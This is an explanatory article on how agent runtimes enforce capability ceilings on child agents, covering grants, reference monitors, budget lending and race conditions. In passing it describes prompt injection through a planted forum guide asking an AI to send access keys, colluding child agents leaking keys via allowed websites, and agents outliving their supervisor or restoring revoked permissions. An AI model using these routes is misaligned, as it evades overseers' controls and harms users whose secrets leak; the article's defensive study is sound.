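# Capability ceilings on child agents: how a runtime enforces them and what it must trust

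## What are a child agent, a capability ceiling and a trusted computing base?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and ordinary software carries it out. Agents read files, run commands, query databases and send messages, and many can also start other agents to do part of the work. The agent that requests another is called the parent, the new agent is called the child, and creating a child is called spawning.

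A capability ceiling is an upper limit on what a child agent may do, set by the parent's own permissions and budget. The software that runs the agents checks the child's limits against the parent's when the child is spawned, then checks each of the child's actions against the child's own limits. These checks can restrain a misbehaving parent or child as long as every action passes through them and nobody alters them. Anyone who controls the machine can alter them, so the ceiling is only as reliable as the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, software and people whose failure can break it.

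Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a web shop to a new version of its payment library. The agent may read and write every file in the project folder, run commands in a shell (a text interface for starting programs) and connect to the internet. It has a budget of two million tokens, the word fragments model providers use to measure and bill text. A subfolder called `docs` holds forty documents, including the library's release notes and a migration guide that a stranger posted on a forum. Reading all forty would leave the agent too little room for the rest of its work, so it spawns a child agent to read them and return a two-page summary. The child needs only to read `docs` and send back text, and 200,000 tokens are enough for that. It doesn't need to write files, open a shell or connect to the internet.

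### From model output to effect

A language model takes in text and puts out text. In many products it runs on the provider's servers, separate from the files it works on. The runtime is the software that connects the model to the files. It starts agents, passes their requests to tools and decides which requests to carry out. The host is the machine the runtime runs on, together with its operating system and administrators. In the example, the host might be the developer's laptop or a rented server. A tool is code that the runtime can execute for an agent, and a tool call is the model's request to execute it.

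When the child opens `docs/migration.md`, the runtime first sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of the work so far. The model's output includes a structured passage naming a tool, `read_file`, and the file's path. Nothing has been read from disk yet. The runtime parses the passage, identifies the agent it came from and looks up that agent's grant, the full record of its capabilities and budget. The grant includes read access to `docs`, so the runtime's own code asks the operating system to open the file. The operating system also checks permissions, but usually those of the user account the runtime runs under. That account may well be the developer's, with access to far more than any child should have. The runtime then adds the file's contents to the model's next input.

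If the model had requested a write to the file instead, the runtime would have stopped at the lookup, returned an error message and left the disk unchanged. The model can only output requests, which the runtime carries out, so the runtime can refuse one without the model's cooperation. For the same reason, a sentence in the model's output saying it has deleted a file is not evidence that any file is gone.

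Spawning a child works the same way. The coding agent's model makes a tool call that describes the task and lists the permissions and budget requested for the child. If the runtime accepts the request, it writes a new grant and opens a conversation with a model, often the same one that drives the parent. The child is essentially a second conversation with its own entry in the runtime's records. It has less authority than the parent only if the runtime records tighter limits for it and enforces them.

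When the runtime runs a shell command, it starts a program that deals directly with the operating system, without going through the runtime for every file it opens. Unless something beneath the runtime narrows the program's access, an agent with a shell has roughly the same access as the user account.

### Authority and ability

A capability is a permission to perform certain operations on a certain resource, such as reading the files in `docs` or connecting to a particular server. The word also has an older, narrower sense in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves whoever presents it is authorized to access the object it names. A runtime can represent permissions with such tickets or with a plain table.

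A capability ceiling limits a child agent's authority, meaning what the runtime lets it do. Most writing about AI uses "capability" to mean ability, or what a model is skilled enough to do. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. The model behind the summarising child may be able to write a script that copies a customer database to a foreign server, but without a shell or a network connection the child can only print the script. A much weaker model with a shell can delete the project by accident. Swapping the child's model for a stronger one increases its ability without changing its authority.

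A ceiling limits a child agent's authority but not its ability, so a more capable model may do more with the same permissions. For example, it could write a subtly false summary that the parent then acts on. The child's grant would cover every request behind that summary, so a runtime that compares requests with grants would have no reason to refuse any of them.

### Why a child needs a ceiling

A model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it can mistake one for the other. The stranger's migration guide might include a paragraph telling any AI that reads it to fetch the access keys from the project's settings file and send them to a given address. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and an agent that follows the planted text is said to be hijacked. If the child had inherited all of the coding agent's permissions, the stranger could now run shell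 commands on the developer's machine. If the child can only read `docs`, the runtime refuses its request for the settings file.

This is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's work. Every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer suspects when someone investigates the misuse of a privilege. If the shop's access keys leak, the developer can rule out any child that could never read them.

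The other reason for a ceiling has to do with spawning itself. Imagine that the developer had denied the coding agent internet access. If the agent could spawn a child that had it, the denial would last for exactly one tool call. Saltzer and Schroeder call the step in question propagation: somebody who has access to an object authorizes somebody else in turn. A ceiling allows propagation but no increase. The child's grant may match the parent's or fall short of it, and because the same rule binds the child when it spawns children of its own, no descendant at any depth can hold more than the first agent did. (What counts as "more" for a file path, a server or a budget is a question in its own right.)

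Least privilege is stricter than the ceiling. A child with a complete copy of the coding agent's grant would stay within the ceiling but have a shell it doesn't need. Because the ceiling only sets a maximum, the developer or the parent agent has to request a smaller grant.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The standards for judging such a check come from military computing. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of specialists how to make that safe. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), concentrated on the malicious user, an authorized person who writes programs to subvert the system. Guards and locked doors do not stop someone who is already inside. A hijacked child is in much the same position, since its place in the system is legitimate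 and its grant is valid.

The panel proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user or program may do. Anderson pictured the list as a matrix, with a row for each party that makes requests and a column for each thing it might reach. The web shop's matrix is small, and a runtime would add a column for the budget.

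| | Files in `docs` | Rest of the project | Shell | Internet | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | read, write | read, write | yes | yes | 2,000,000 tokens |
| Summarising child | read | none | no | no | 200,000 tokens |

A reference monitor must meet three requirements. It must be tamperproof, because a check that somebody can change gives no protection. The system must always invoke it; Anderson argued that any programs that can run without it become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know whether it works in all cases.

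The report applied these requirements to the HIS 635, a computer of the time, and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a sort of reference monitor. But to use a disk or a printer, the program had to call GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. GCOS III itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. The same objection applies to any agent runtime whose permission-checking code is scattered through a large application.

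Saltzer and Schroeder turned the requirement of constant invocation into a design principle, complete mediation, which requires every access to every object to be checked for authority. This covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. A system that caches the result of a check must update it when anyone's authority changes. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which matters a good deal once agents have children. If the summarising child could pass off a request as the coding agent's, the runtime would perform its check correctly but use the coding agent's permissions instead of the child's.

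The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), the standard for grading computer systems that were to handle classified data, popularized the term "trusted computing base". The standard, generally called the Orange Book after its cover, uses the term for the security-relevant portions of a system. It requires protecting them for as long as the system exists, because no computer is truly secure if the mechanisms that enforce its policy are open to unauthorized modification.

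"Trusted" here means that security depends on a part, whether or not the part deserves it. A smaller TCB means security depends on less, and the 1985 edition of the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* notes that in the strongest products most components "can be completely untrusted". In the web shop example, the models are outside the TCB, so a designer can assume that all their output is hostile and still expect the ceiling to hold. The runtime's check belongs to the TCB, and so does whatever could change that check, including the operating system and, by the same reasoning, the people who administer the host.

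The Department of Defense made two changes in the 1985 edition that are relevant to child agents. In the rules for design documentation, it changed "tamperproof" to the more modest "tamper resistant". For the top classes of system, it added a clause requiring the TCB to ensure that any process created to act for a user has authorizations "dominated by the clearance and authorization of that user". This is equivalent to a capability ceiling if the user is a parent agent and the process is its child.

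### Three attackers

Whether a ceiling holds depends on who is trying to get past it.

The weakest attacker has hijacked the child by writing something it read. This attacker can, in effect, choose the child's tool calls, but the runtime and the host still work as designed. The attacker can use everything in the child's grant and can also influence the child's summary, which goes straight into the parent's input.

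A hijacked parent is worse. The planted text has reached the coding agent, perhaps from a web page or through that summary, and the attacker now directs an agent that legitimately holds a shell and an internet connection. The attacker can also make the agent request a child with more authority than the parent has, a hundred children at once, or a child whose task description is itself an attack. The ceiling is meant to block the request for more authority, but it doesn't remove any authority the parent already has.

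Host control is the power to change the runtime's code, stored data or memory, or the operating system beneath it. Someone with host control does not need to use a model. Administrators have it, and so does an intruder with a stolen administrator password. In 1972 Anderson warned that a single hostile user could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its controls. The reference monitor was meant to prevent this, but the concept assumed that other measures would provide physical security. Whoever hijacks the coding agent also gains host control if the agent's shell can write to the files where the runtime keeps its code or grants.

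## What does it mean for a child to have less than its parent?

To enforce a ceiling, a runtime needs a rule for deciding whether any given grant lies within another. When grants are plain lists of permissions, the runtime can use the subset relation. A set A is a subset of B, written A ⊆ B, if everything in A is also in B. A parent that may read `docs`, write to `docs` and run the shop's tests can give a child any selection of those three permissions, including all or none.

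*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines attenuation to mean that, at every delegation step, the child's capabilities are a subset of the parent's. The possible sets range from everything the person or agent at the start of the chain holds down to the empty set. The paper describes each delegation as a move downward, though its definition also lets a child have all of its parent's capabilities.

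The subset relation is transitive, meaning that a subset of a subset of A is itself a subset of A. The runtime therefore only needs to compare each new agent's capabilities with those of its immediate parent, provided nobody enlarges a grant afterwards.

### Grants with several axes

Most grants mix lists with numbers. Write a grant as G = (P, N, b), where P is a set of file permissions, N is the set of servers the agent may contact and b is its budget in tokens. A child's grant G′ = (P′, N′, b′) is within G, written G′ ≤ G, if

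P′ ⊆ P, N′ ⊆ N and b′ ≤ b.

All three conditions must hold, so asking for less on one axis doesn't offset asking for more on another. For example, a child that asks for only a tenth of its parent's budget still exceeds the ceiling if it also asks for access to one server the parent may not contact.

Other designs compare permissions in the same way but along different axes. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each of eight resource types, such as the filesystem, the network and the shell, a level of none, read, write or admin. One set of permissions is within another if its level is no higher for any resource type. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) compares the purpose of the work, the labels on the data, the operations, the destinations for data and the number of further delegations allowed. In its example, an agent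 summarising a confidential contract may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and may send results to the user or to an internal destination. The agent can create a formatting child that may only transform and transmit, and only to the user. If the agent tries to add an outside web address to the child's destinations, the monitor rejects the grant before the child starts.

Suppose the coding agent in the web shop also needs a version checker, a child that looks up the current release on the payment library's website. The table leaves out the shell, which only the coding agent has.

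| Grant | May read | May write | May contact | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | whole project | whole project | any server | 2,000,000 |
| Summarising child | `docs` | nothing | nothing | 200,000 |
| Version checker | `docs/release-notes.md`, `package.json` | nothing | the library's website | 300,000 |
| Largest grant within both children's | `docs/release-notes.md` | nothing | nothing | 200,000 |
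| Oversized request | `docs` | nothing | nothing | 2,500,000 |

Both children are within the coding agent's grant. The oversized request asks for far fewer files than the coding agent has, but it falls outside the grant because it exceeds the budget.

Neither of the two children's grants is less than the other. The summarising child can read more of `docs`, while the version checker has a website, another file and more tokens, so neither child could spawn the other. Grants therefore form a partial order, unlike whole numbers, where one of any two is always at least as large as the other.

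The fourth row is the meet of the two children's grants, the largest grant that lies within both. It consists of the intersection of each pair of sets and the smaller of each pair of numbers. A runtime can safely combine a requested role with a parent's limits by taking their meet. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The runtime includes a machine-checked theorem that restricting a role by a parent's grant never produces a grant that exceeds the parent's. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that intersects several limits again each time an agent acts.

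Ordinary products also have grants that can't be compared. *AuthorityLens* (2026) tabulates the permissions of the built-in agent types in OpenCode, a coding agent. The planning type may update the to-do list and start children but may not use the file-editing tool, while the general type may use that tool but may not do the other two. The table also shows that the exploring type can read `.env`, the file where projects usually keep their access keys, without asking anyone, whereas the main building type has to ask. If "deny" ranks below "ask" and "ask" below "allow", an explorer has more authority than a builder to read that file, even though OpenCode describes the explorer as read-only. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests a reason: OpenCode's children inherit only their parent's "deny" rules, so a rule that makes the parent ask first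 would not reach the child.

### Equal copies and strict descent

"No more than the parent" and "strictly less than the parent" are different rules, and they have different consequences for long chains of agents.

The strict rule requires every child to lack at least one permission its parent has. If the first agent has n permissions that can't be granted in part, each of its children has at most n − 1, each grandchild has at most n − 2, and any agent in generation n has none. An agent with no permissions can't create a child with fewer, so there can be at most n generations below the first agent.

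The weaker rule sets no such limit. The coding agent can spawn an exact copy of itself, which can spawn another, and each copy passes the check because it has no more than its parent. The chain can continue until something else stops it, such as a budget the copies must share.

The strict rule doesn't help much if the grant includes a number. A child with the coding agent's full permissions and 1,999,999 tokens has strictly less than its parent, and a chain in which each agent gives its child one token fewer could run for two million generations. The strict rule is also a poor way to enforce least privilege, because a parent can satisfy it by withholding something worthless.

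Designers usually let a child equal its parent on most axes but add a counter that must fall with each delegation. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) lets a child's token, a signed permission, have the same number of permitted calls and the same expiry time as its parent's, but requires it to have fewer remaining delegations. Tran-Truong and colleagues have the same rule, and an agent whose counter has reached zero can't delegate. The counter limits the length of a delegation chain but not how many children each agent has. With a depth of three and ten children per agent, the first agent could still have 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 descendants.

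### When permissions are patterns

Comparing lists is easy because the runtime only has to look up each of the child's entries in the parent's list. But administrators seldom list every file. They write patterns such as `docs/*`, which may match infinitely many names. The runtime then has to check whether every name that matches the child's pattern also matches the parent's, without trying them all.

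The comparison is still simple when the wildcard can only come at the end. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for software that manages groups of agents, counts `read:data` as a narrower form of `read:*`. An exact-match check would not find `read:data` in the parent's list and would reject a harmless request. Tran-Truong and colleagues also compare purposes by prefix, but only where the prefix ends at a slash. Otherwise, permission for `docs` would also cover a folder called `docs-private`.

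Patterns with exceptions, alternatives or wildcards in the middle are harder to compare. A program can always decide whether one textbook regular expression covers another, but the known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the patterns. A runtime can avoid this by accepting only simple patterns, or by refusing any comparison it can't settle quickly.

Notation can also cause a comparison to rank credentials backwards. In the AgentMesh draft, a credential with an empty resource list may access every resource, so a comparison that treated the list as an ordinary set would rank the most powerful credential as the weakest. The draft does forbid a parent from delegating the capability `*`, which matches every request, so a parent has to name the capabilities it delegates.

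Even a correct comparison of path names may give the wrong answer about which files an agent can reach. The path `docs/../settings` begins with `docs` but leads out of it, and a symbolic link inside `docs` can point anywhere on the disk. L3M has a proof that its file tools can't accept a path whose text leads out of the agent's folders. Where a link leads depends on what is on the disk at that moment, so L3M checks links when the agent uses the path.

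Shell commands are harder to compare, because a command's text is a poor guide to its effects. Suppose the parent may run any command and the child may run only `npm test`, which starts a JavaScript project's tests. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's `package.json` specifies, so a child that can edit that file can choose the command. No general procedure can determine everything a program will do from its text, so a runtime can't rank arbitrary commands by the authority they give.

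The axes overlap here as well. In the OpenCode table, the planning and exploring types lack the editing tool but are allowed to run shell commands, which can usually write files too. Comparing authority axis by axis would show a reduction that may not exist.

Some designs give up detail to keep the comparison reliable. Bhardwaj's four levels are easy to compare, but they can't distinguish a child that may write to one folder from a child that may write to the whole disk. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao instead require the child's action and resource to be identical to the parent's. Their runtime never has to compare two patterns, but a parent can't narrow a token for the whole project to `docs` for a child; it must already have a token for `docs`.

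### A trust score as a ceiling

A single number would avoid all these difficulties, and Microsoft's AgentMesh uses one, giving each agent a trust score from 0 to 1000. *ADR 0016* (2026), a Microsoft architecture decision record dated 16 May, describes a fault in how delegation used this score. A new child started at the default of 500, whatever its parent's score, and could reach 1000 through good behaviour. A parent with a score of 300 could therefore create a child that immediately outranked it.

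This mattered because scores control access, and a distrusted parent could get round its own restriction by creating a child. Under the defaults in Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), an agent with a score of 300 may not communicate through the trust bridge, the component that manages relations with other agents. At 500 its communication is restricted, and from 700 it is full.

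Under the rule that Microsoft adopted, the parent's current score becomes the child's ceiling:

starting score = min(initial score, ceiling).

The same ceiling applies to every later update. Further down the chain, each new ceiling is the smaller of the parent's ceiling and the requested ceiling. The child of a parent with a score of 300 now starts at 300 and can't rise above it. Microsoft accepts that this may hold back a good child whose parent has a low score, and leaves operators to adjust the parent's score or set a ceiling themselves.

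The record ties the child's ceiling to the parent's score at the time of delegation. If the parent's score later drops from 800 to 250, the child's ceiling is still 800, so the child may again have a higher score than its parent.

It is doubtful that a score can rank agents by authority at all. Any two scores can be compared, but the grants held by the summarising child and the version checker can't, so scoring them 400 and 600 would create a ranking that their permissions don't support. The score also measures something other than authority, since Microsoft calculates it from policy compliance, efficient use of resources, output quality, security behaviour and collaboration. Output quality has a weight of 0.20, so in a weighted sum an agent whose work went from perfect to useless would lose 200 points. An agent that fell from 700 to 500 this way would lose full communication, even though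 its list of permissions hadn't changed.

If every gate requires a minimum score, an agent with a higher score can pass every gate that a lower-scoring agent can. The score is best treated as one more dimension of the grant, alongside the permissions, and AgentMesh compares permission lists separately. Capping the score closes the route that the decision record describes, but a child with a low score and the wrong permission could still do harm.

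### Two children with the parent's power

Checking each child against its parent also doesn't stop two children from doing together what neither could do alone. Suppose the coding agent spawns one child that can read the shop's access keys but can't contact any server, and another that can send data to the internet but can't read the keys. Each has less authority than the parent. But if the first child puts a key in its report and the parent passes that report to the second, the second can send the key to a stranger.

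The ceiling has held throughout. The parent could already read keys and send data, and if two grants are each within a third, the smallest grant that covers both is within it too. For permissions, then, a group of children can't exceed the parent, but it can recover everything the developer hoped to separate. (Budgets behave differently, because two children can each spend their full allowance.)

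Ordinary permission checks don't catch the transfer. In AgentCap, an agent that receives information from another gains no right to open the source it came from, but the sending child doesn't need that right because it already has the text. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove more generally that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent a leak to a destination that is permitted and visible to outsiders. The library's website is such a destination for the version checker, which could leak a key by hiding it in the addresses it requests.

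One remedy is to forbid certain combinations of permissions. AgentCap's policy engine can deny a permission that would complete a forbidden combination with others held in the same session. A separate tool checks the policy before deployment and flags cases where access to sensitive data can coexist with an outside channel. The policy's author still has to recognise which combinations are dangerous. In the web shop, such a rule would also affect the coding agent, which has both permissions.

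Another remedy is to limit what the children can tell each other. Eisenach and colleagues describe a private agent that can read a project's source code but has no network, and a researcher that has a network but can't read the project. They communicate only by mail. Let S be the source code, M all the mail from the private agent, E everything the researcher sends out and Z the public information available. If the researcher learns about S only through M, and M always has a fixed length of k bytes, then

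I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

Here I measures how much information one thing gives about another, and H measures how much information a message contains. The first step holds because the researcher can't pass on more information about the source than it received. The second holds because a message can't give more information about the source than it contains, and the last holds because a byte has eight bits. So the researcher can send at most 8k bits of information about the source, however long its output is.

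The bound protects a large codebase much better than it protects a key, because a 32-byte key fits in a 32-byte message. It also fails if the agents have another channel, such as a shared file or the timing of their mail. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the grants alone don't rule out such channels and that L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on the amount of mail.

### Why a runtime can't check for lower ability

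A developer might want a child to be less able than its parent as well as less powerful. The runtime can check some related properties. It can compare permissions and budgets, and it can check the child's model identifier, the name used to request a model from a provider, against a list of approved names. If someone has ranked the models on that list, the runtime can also reject any model ranked above the parent's. But the ranking is that person's judgement, and the runtime checks only the name's position in it.

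The runtime makes a grant true by refusing whatever the grant doesn't cover. If a child is recorded as bad at programming, the runtime does nothing to make that true, so someone would have to test it. A test shows what a model did on certain tasks under certain conditions. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that a different prompt, more attempts or a better tool would have brought it out. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance elicitation.

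A test result should include the settings used. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, for example, ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning effort set to none. A low score under that setting wouldn't show what the model could do with reasoning switched on, and the model identifier might be the same in both cases.

Tools also matter, and an agent may acquire them after the runtime creates it. In L3M, an agent that keeps repeating a series of steps can write them as a program and use it as a tool from its next start. For example, a program can scan every file in a folder for unfinished items and give the model a summary, so the agent doesn't need a model call for each file. Eisenach and colleagues summarize this as "Capability grows; authority does not", using "capability" to mean ability. They include the usefulness of such programs in their evaluation on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for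 agents. They also list an agent's instructions and tools among the things developers could tune to improve it, but report no measured gain from doing so.

Even perfect measurements wouldn't always rank one model above another, because one may be better at programming and the other at persuading people. Their abilities can be as hard to order as the two children's grants. The developer may still choose a smaller model for the summarising child because it costs less, but that's no reason to give the child a shell or an internet connection that a stronger model wouldn't get.

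## How does a runtime check the ceiling when a child is created?

Before the runtime compares the child's requested grant with the parent's, it has to identify the right parent and look up that parent's current limits. After the comparison, it has to make sure that the child it starts is the one it approved and that the same budget hasn't been allocated to another child.

In the web shop, the coding agent creates the version checker with a tool call that specifies a task, two files to read, one website and 300,000 tokens. A careful runtime handles the call in eight steps.

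1. Identify the parent from the runtime's own records. The runtime knows which conversation produced the tool call, so it can ignore any parent's name in the request itself. Otherwise a hijacked summarising child could write the coding agent's name there and obtain a child with internet access.

2. Read the parent's current grant from storage. An old copy would let an agent pass on access that the developer took away an hour ago. The runtime also checks that the parent may still delegate at all. The monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues designed refuses if the parent is no longer active.

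3. Put the request in standard form. The runtime resolves `docs/../settings` to `settings` and gives every missing field an explicit value. If it skips this, it compares spellings instead of resources. Empty fields are a particular nuisance. In the current format of *Agent libOS*, a missing list of permitted effects adds no restriction and an empty list forbids everything, but in the older format an empty list meant no restriction. The runtime has to convert old records without changing what they meant.

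4. Compare the request with the parent's grant, axis by axis. The budget has to fit within what the parent has left, which may be much less than it started with. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds the expiry time, so that a child's grant can't outlast its parent's. Somebody also has to tell the runtime that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats that ordering as specific to each domain, so no general-purpose runtime can ship with a complete one. Some products leave the comparison out: Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, by default gives children every tool except four for managing sessions, shell included.

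5. Refuse the request if any axis fails, or reduce it until it fits. A runtime that only logs the failure and carries on has no ceiling.

6. Reserve the child's budget by deducting it from the parent's balance. Without the deduction, the next child can claim the same tokens.

7. Record the child, its parent, its grant and its loan. The runtime needs this record to check the child's later actions and to find the child when somebody wants to stop it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes what happens when such tracking fails: an operator terminates a supervising agent, and the agents it launched keep running, invisible and ungoverned.

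8. Start the child. If the runtime opens the child's conversation any earlier, the child can act before it has limits.

A runtime may add its own rules to the fourth step. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao require an explicit rule for each pair of agent types, so a summariser can't create a deployment agent unless a rule allows it.

The eight steps also have to cover every way of creating an agent, and spawning is seldom the only one. Some runtimes can copy an agent or restore one from a saved state. Without these checks, an agent could save itself, lose a permission, and come back as a copy that still has it. When Agent libOS starts a copy from a saved state, it drops permissions that have since expired or been revoked, and it reserves the copy's budget against the current parent. In L3M, agents can write programs that create children, but those programs go through the same check as an ordinary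 spawn request.

### L3M's tree of grants

L3M keeps its agents' work and records in Git, a system that stores successive versions of files. A human writes the grant of the first agent, the root, and no agent can change it. Agents' names nest like folders, so the coding agent `shop/main` might have a version checker named `shop/main/versions`. A ledger lists the agents, their parents and the grants issued to them, and L3M only ever adds entries to it.

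When an agent asks for a child, L3M looks up what the ledger currently records for the parent and compares the request with it. L3M accepts a request that fits, and rejects a wider one rather than narrowing it. For instance, if a parent that may contact only the library's website asks for a child that may contact any server, the parent gets an error and no child is created.

The right to spawn is one of the axes and has three levels. An agent at `off` can't create children. At `drive`, it can create only children that L3M retires as soon as the call that started them returns. An agent at `persist` can leave children running. The coding agent needs only `drive` to have forty documents summarised, since it waits for the summary anyway. Retiring a child deletes its grant, after which nothing can run under the child's name. Retiring a parent also retires its whole subtree, deepest agents first.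 L3M therefore handles the orphaned agents of the seventh step partly through the grant itself.

An agent may issue grants to its children but never to itself. Eisenach and colleagues present this as one case of a broader rule that whoever can cause an effect may not also authorize it. L3M stores an agent's grant in a part of the repository that the agent cannot write to unless a human has given it an unsandboxed shell.

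### What the theorems prove

Eisenach and colleagues state several of these rules as theorems about L3M's own code. Lean checks the proofs when it builds the program, so the build fails if a code change breaks a proved property. Three of the theorems are about a child's permissions, and they cover quite different properties.

The theorem `grant_restrict_le` shows that restricting a role by a parent's grant (taking their meet) never gives more than the parent has. Because the theorem is only about this operation, it would also hold in a runtime that trimmed every oversized request, and it doesn't establish which grant L3M records for a new child.

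`spawn_persist_within_parent` is the theorem that if L3M admits a spawn request, the grant it records for the child lies within the grant of the parent it looked up. It matters that the theorem covers the recorded grant, because a runtime with a programming error could check one grant and store another. The theorem covers a single decision to admit a child, not a whole run.

The theorem for the tree is `descendant_bounded_by_root_grant`. Descendants' grants, as L3M stores them, do not always lie within the root's, even though "no more than" is transitive. The source code contains a counterexample one level down.

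Permissions that an agent has because of its name complicate the check. The coding agent can always use its own branches (lines of saved versions in Git) and its own mail, so its stored grant doesn't list them. It may share them with a child, but the child's grant has to list them. The child's stored grant then has an entry that its parent's lacks, even though the coding agent had that access all along.

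Eisenach and colleagues repair the statement by adding the unlisted permissions back. Let a₀ be the root, a₁ its child, and so on down to a descendant aₙ. Write G(a) for an agent's stored grant and own(a) for the branches and mail that come with its name. Then

G(aₙ) ≤ G(a₀) + own(a₀) + own(a₁) + … + own(aₙ₋₁),

where + means adding those permissions to the grant. The bound loosens slightly with each generation, since every ancestor contributes its own branches and mail. It never loosens enough to admit a shell or a website that the root didn't have.

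Two further limits concern grants that change after the child has started. L3M lets an agent issue a new grant to an existing descendant, and it checks this regrant against the issuer, which may be a grandparent. For example, suppose the coding agent has an offline child working on `docs`, and that child has an offline child of its own. If the coding agent gives the grandchild access to the library's website, L3M accepts the grant because the coding agent has that access. The grandchild is still within the root's bound, but it has more authority than its own parent.

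The coding agent could have spawned a new child with the same access, so the tree gains no new access. But L3M by default lets an agent send mail to its descendants, so the offline child can now ask the grandchild to fetch a page. A developer who relies on an agent being offline also has to check what its descendants can access.

A human's regrant is different because no grant limits the human. The developer may let the version checker publish packages, even though the coding agent never could. The proof covers only ledgers that the agents themselves can produce, so the theorem's bound over the tree doesn't apply after a human's regrant, although L3M still checks each new spawn request. It's hard to see how a useful runtime could avoid this, since people need some way to add authority.

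### Lending a budget

A runtime can copy a permission to ten children without giving them anything the parent lacks. If it copies a budget, it creates money.

Suppose a parent has 100 units, which in L3M would be 100 model calls, and requests three children. If the runtime only checks that each child's allowance is no more than 100, it can give all three the full amount. Each child is within the ceiling, but together they can use 300 units, or 400 with the parent if it keeps its own 100.

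Under lending, whatever the child receives leaves the parent's account.

| Event | Parent can still spend | Children hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any loan | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| First child borrows 40 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Second child borrows 35 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Third child asks for 100, refused | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Third child borrows 25 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first child can lend 15 of its 40 to a child of its own and keep 25, and the total for the tree is still 100. L3M works this way. It refuses a loan larger than the parent's remaining balance and returns a child's loan to the parent when the child retires.

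The corresponding theorem has the name `global_budget_bounded_by_root`, which is broader than what Eisenach and colleagues prove. It covers one successful batch of loans. If the parent's limit is p, the loans are c₁ to cₙ and the parent has r left afterwards, then

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + r ≤ p.

This does not cover later loans or the return of old ones. Suppose the first child spends 30 of its 40 and retires, and a faulty runtime credits the parent with the whole 40 instead of the remaining 10. A tree with a budget of 100 could then spend 130, even though every batch of loans satisfied the inequality. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a bound for a whole run needs a further proof about loans, returns and updates.

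Agent libOS charges each use to the agent responsible and to all of its ancestors, instead of lending budget to children. If a parent and its three children each have a limit of 100, the children can use at most 100 between them. Tokens don't go unused because one child asked for too many. But a child stuck in a loop can use up its siblings' budget as well as its own, which it can't do with a loan.

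### Changes between the check and the start

Both methods depend on the runtime treating the check and the deduction as one step. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reports a test in which they were separate, and three children sharing a budget of 60 units spent 69 in every one of 30 trials. Each child checked that its estimated cost of 31 units would fit, called Claude Haiku 4.5, and recorded the actual cost of 23 only after the model replied. While one child waited for its reply, the program moved on to the next, so all three checked against the full balance of 60.

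Khan then tried several remedies, also with 30 trials each, and none of them overspent:

| Method | Budget | Children admitted | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Lock the balance while checking and reserving | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Split the budget equally in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Split the budget equally in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 |

In the third row, the parent lent its budget in equal shares. Each child got 20 units but needed to reserve 31, so none could start, even though the whole budget was much more than enough for one of them. A parent that lends has to estimate its children's needs fairly well.

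Khan wrote the faulty program to produce the race and ran the model with its randomness set to zero, so the 30 trials show how the race can happen but don't measure how often it does. There is some evidence that it occurs in practice, since 11 of the 110 reports Khan catalogued of budget problems and missing budget controls in open-source agent projects belong to this group. That number is rough, because two people sorting the reports agreed only moderately on the groups. A lock prevents the race if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere. Khan's own version, in the programming language Rust, makes the budget a value that code can't copy, and the compiler rejects a program in which two children hold the same one.

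Permissions have a similar race. The runtime checks that the coding agent's grant includes internet access and approves the version checker. While the runtime waits a few seconds for the model provider to accept a new conversation, the developer revokes the coding agent's internet access. The runtime then starts the version checker with access that its parent no longer has.

Rereading the grant just before the child starts shortens the gap but doesn't close it. The runtime can close it by reading the grant, checking the child against it, reserving the budget and recording the child in a single transaction, a database operation that either completes as a whole or changes nothing. If the revocation comes before the transaction, the runtime refuses the child. If it comes after, the child is already on record and the revocation can reach it. Agent libOS combines the two measures for operations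 that leave the runtime. It authorizes and reserves in one transaction, then checks the permissions again immediately before sending the request.

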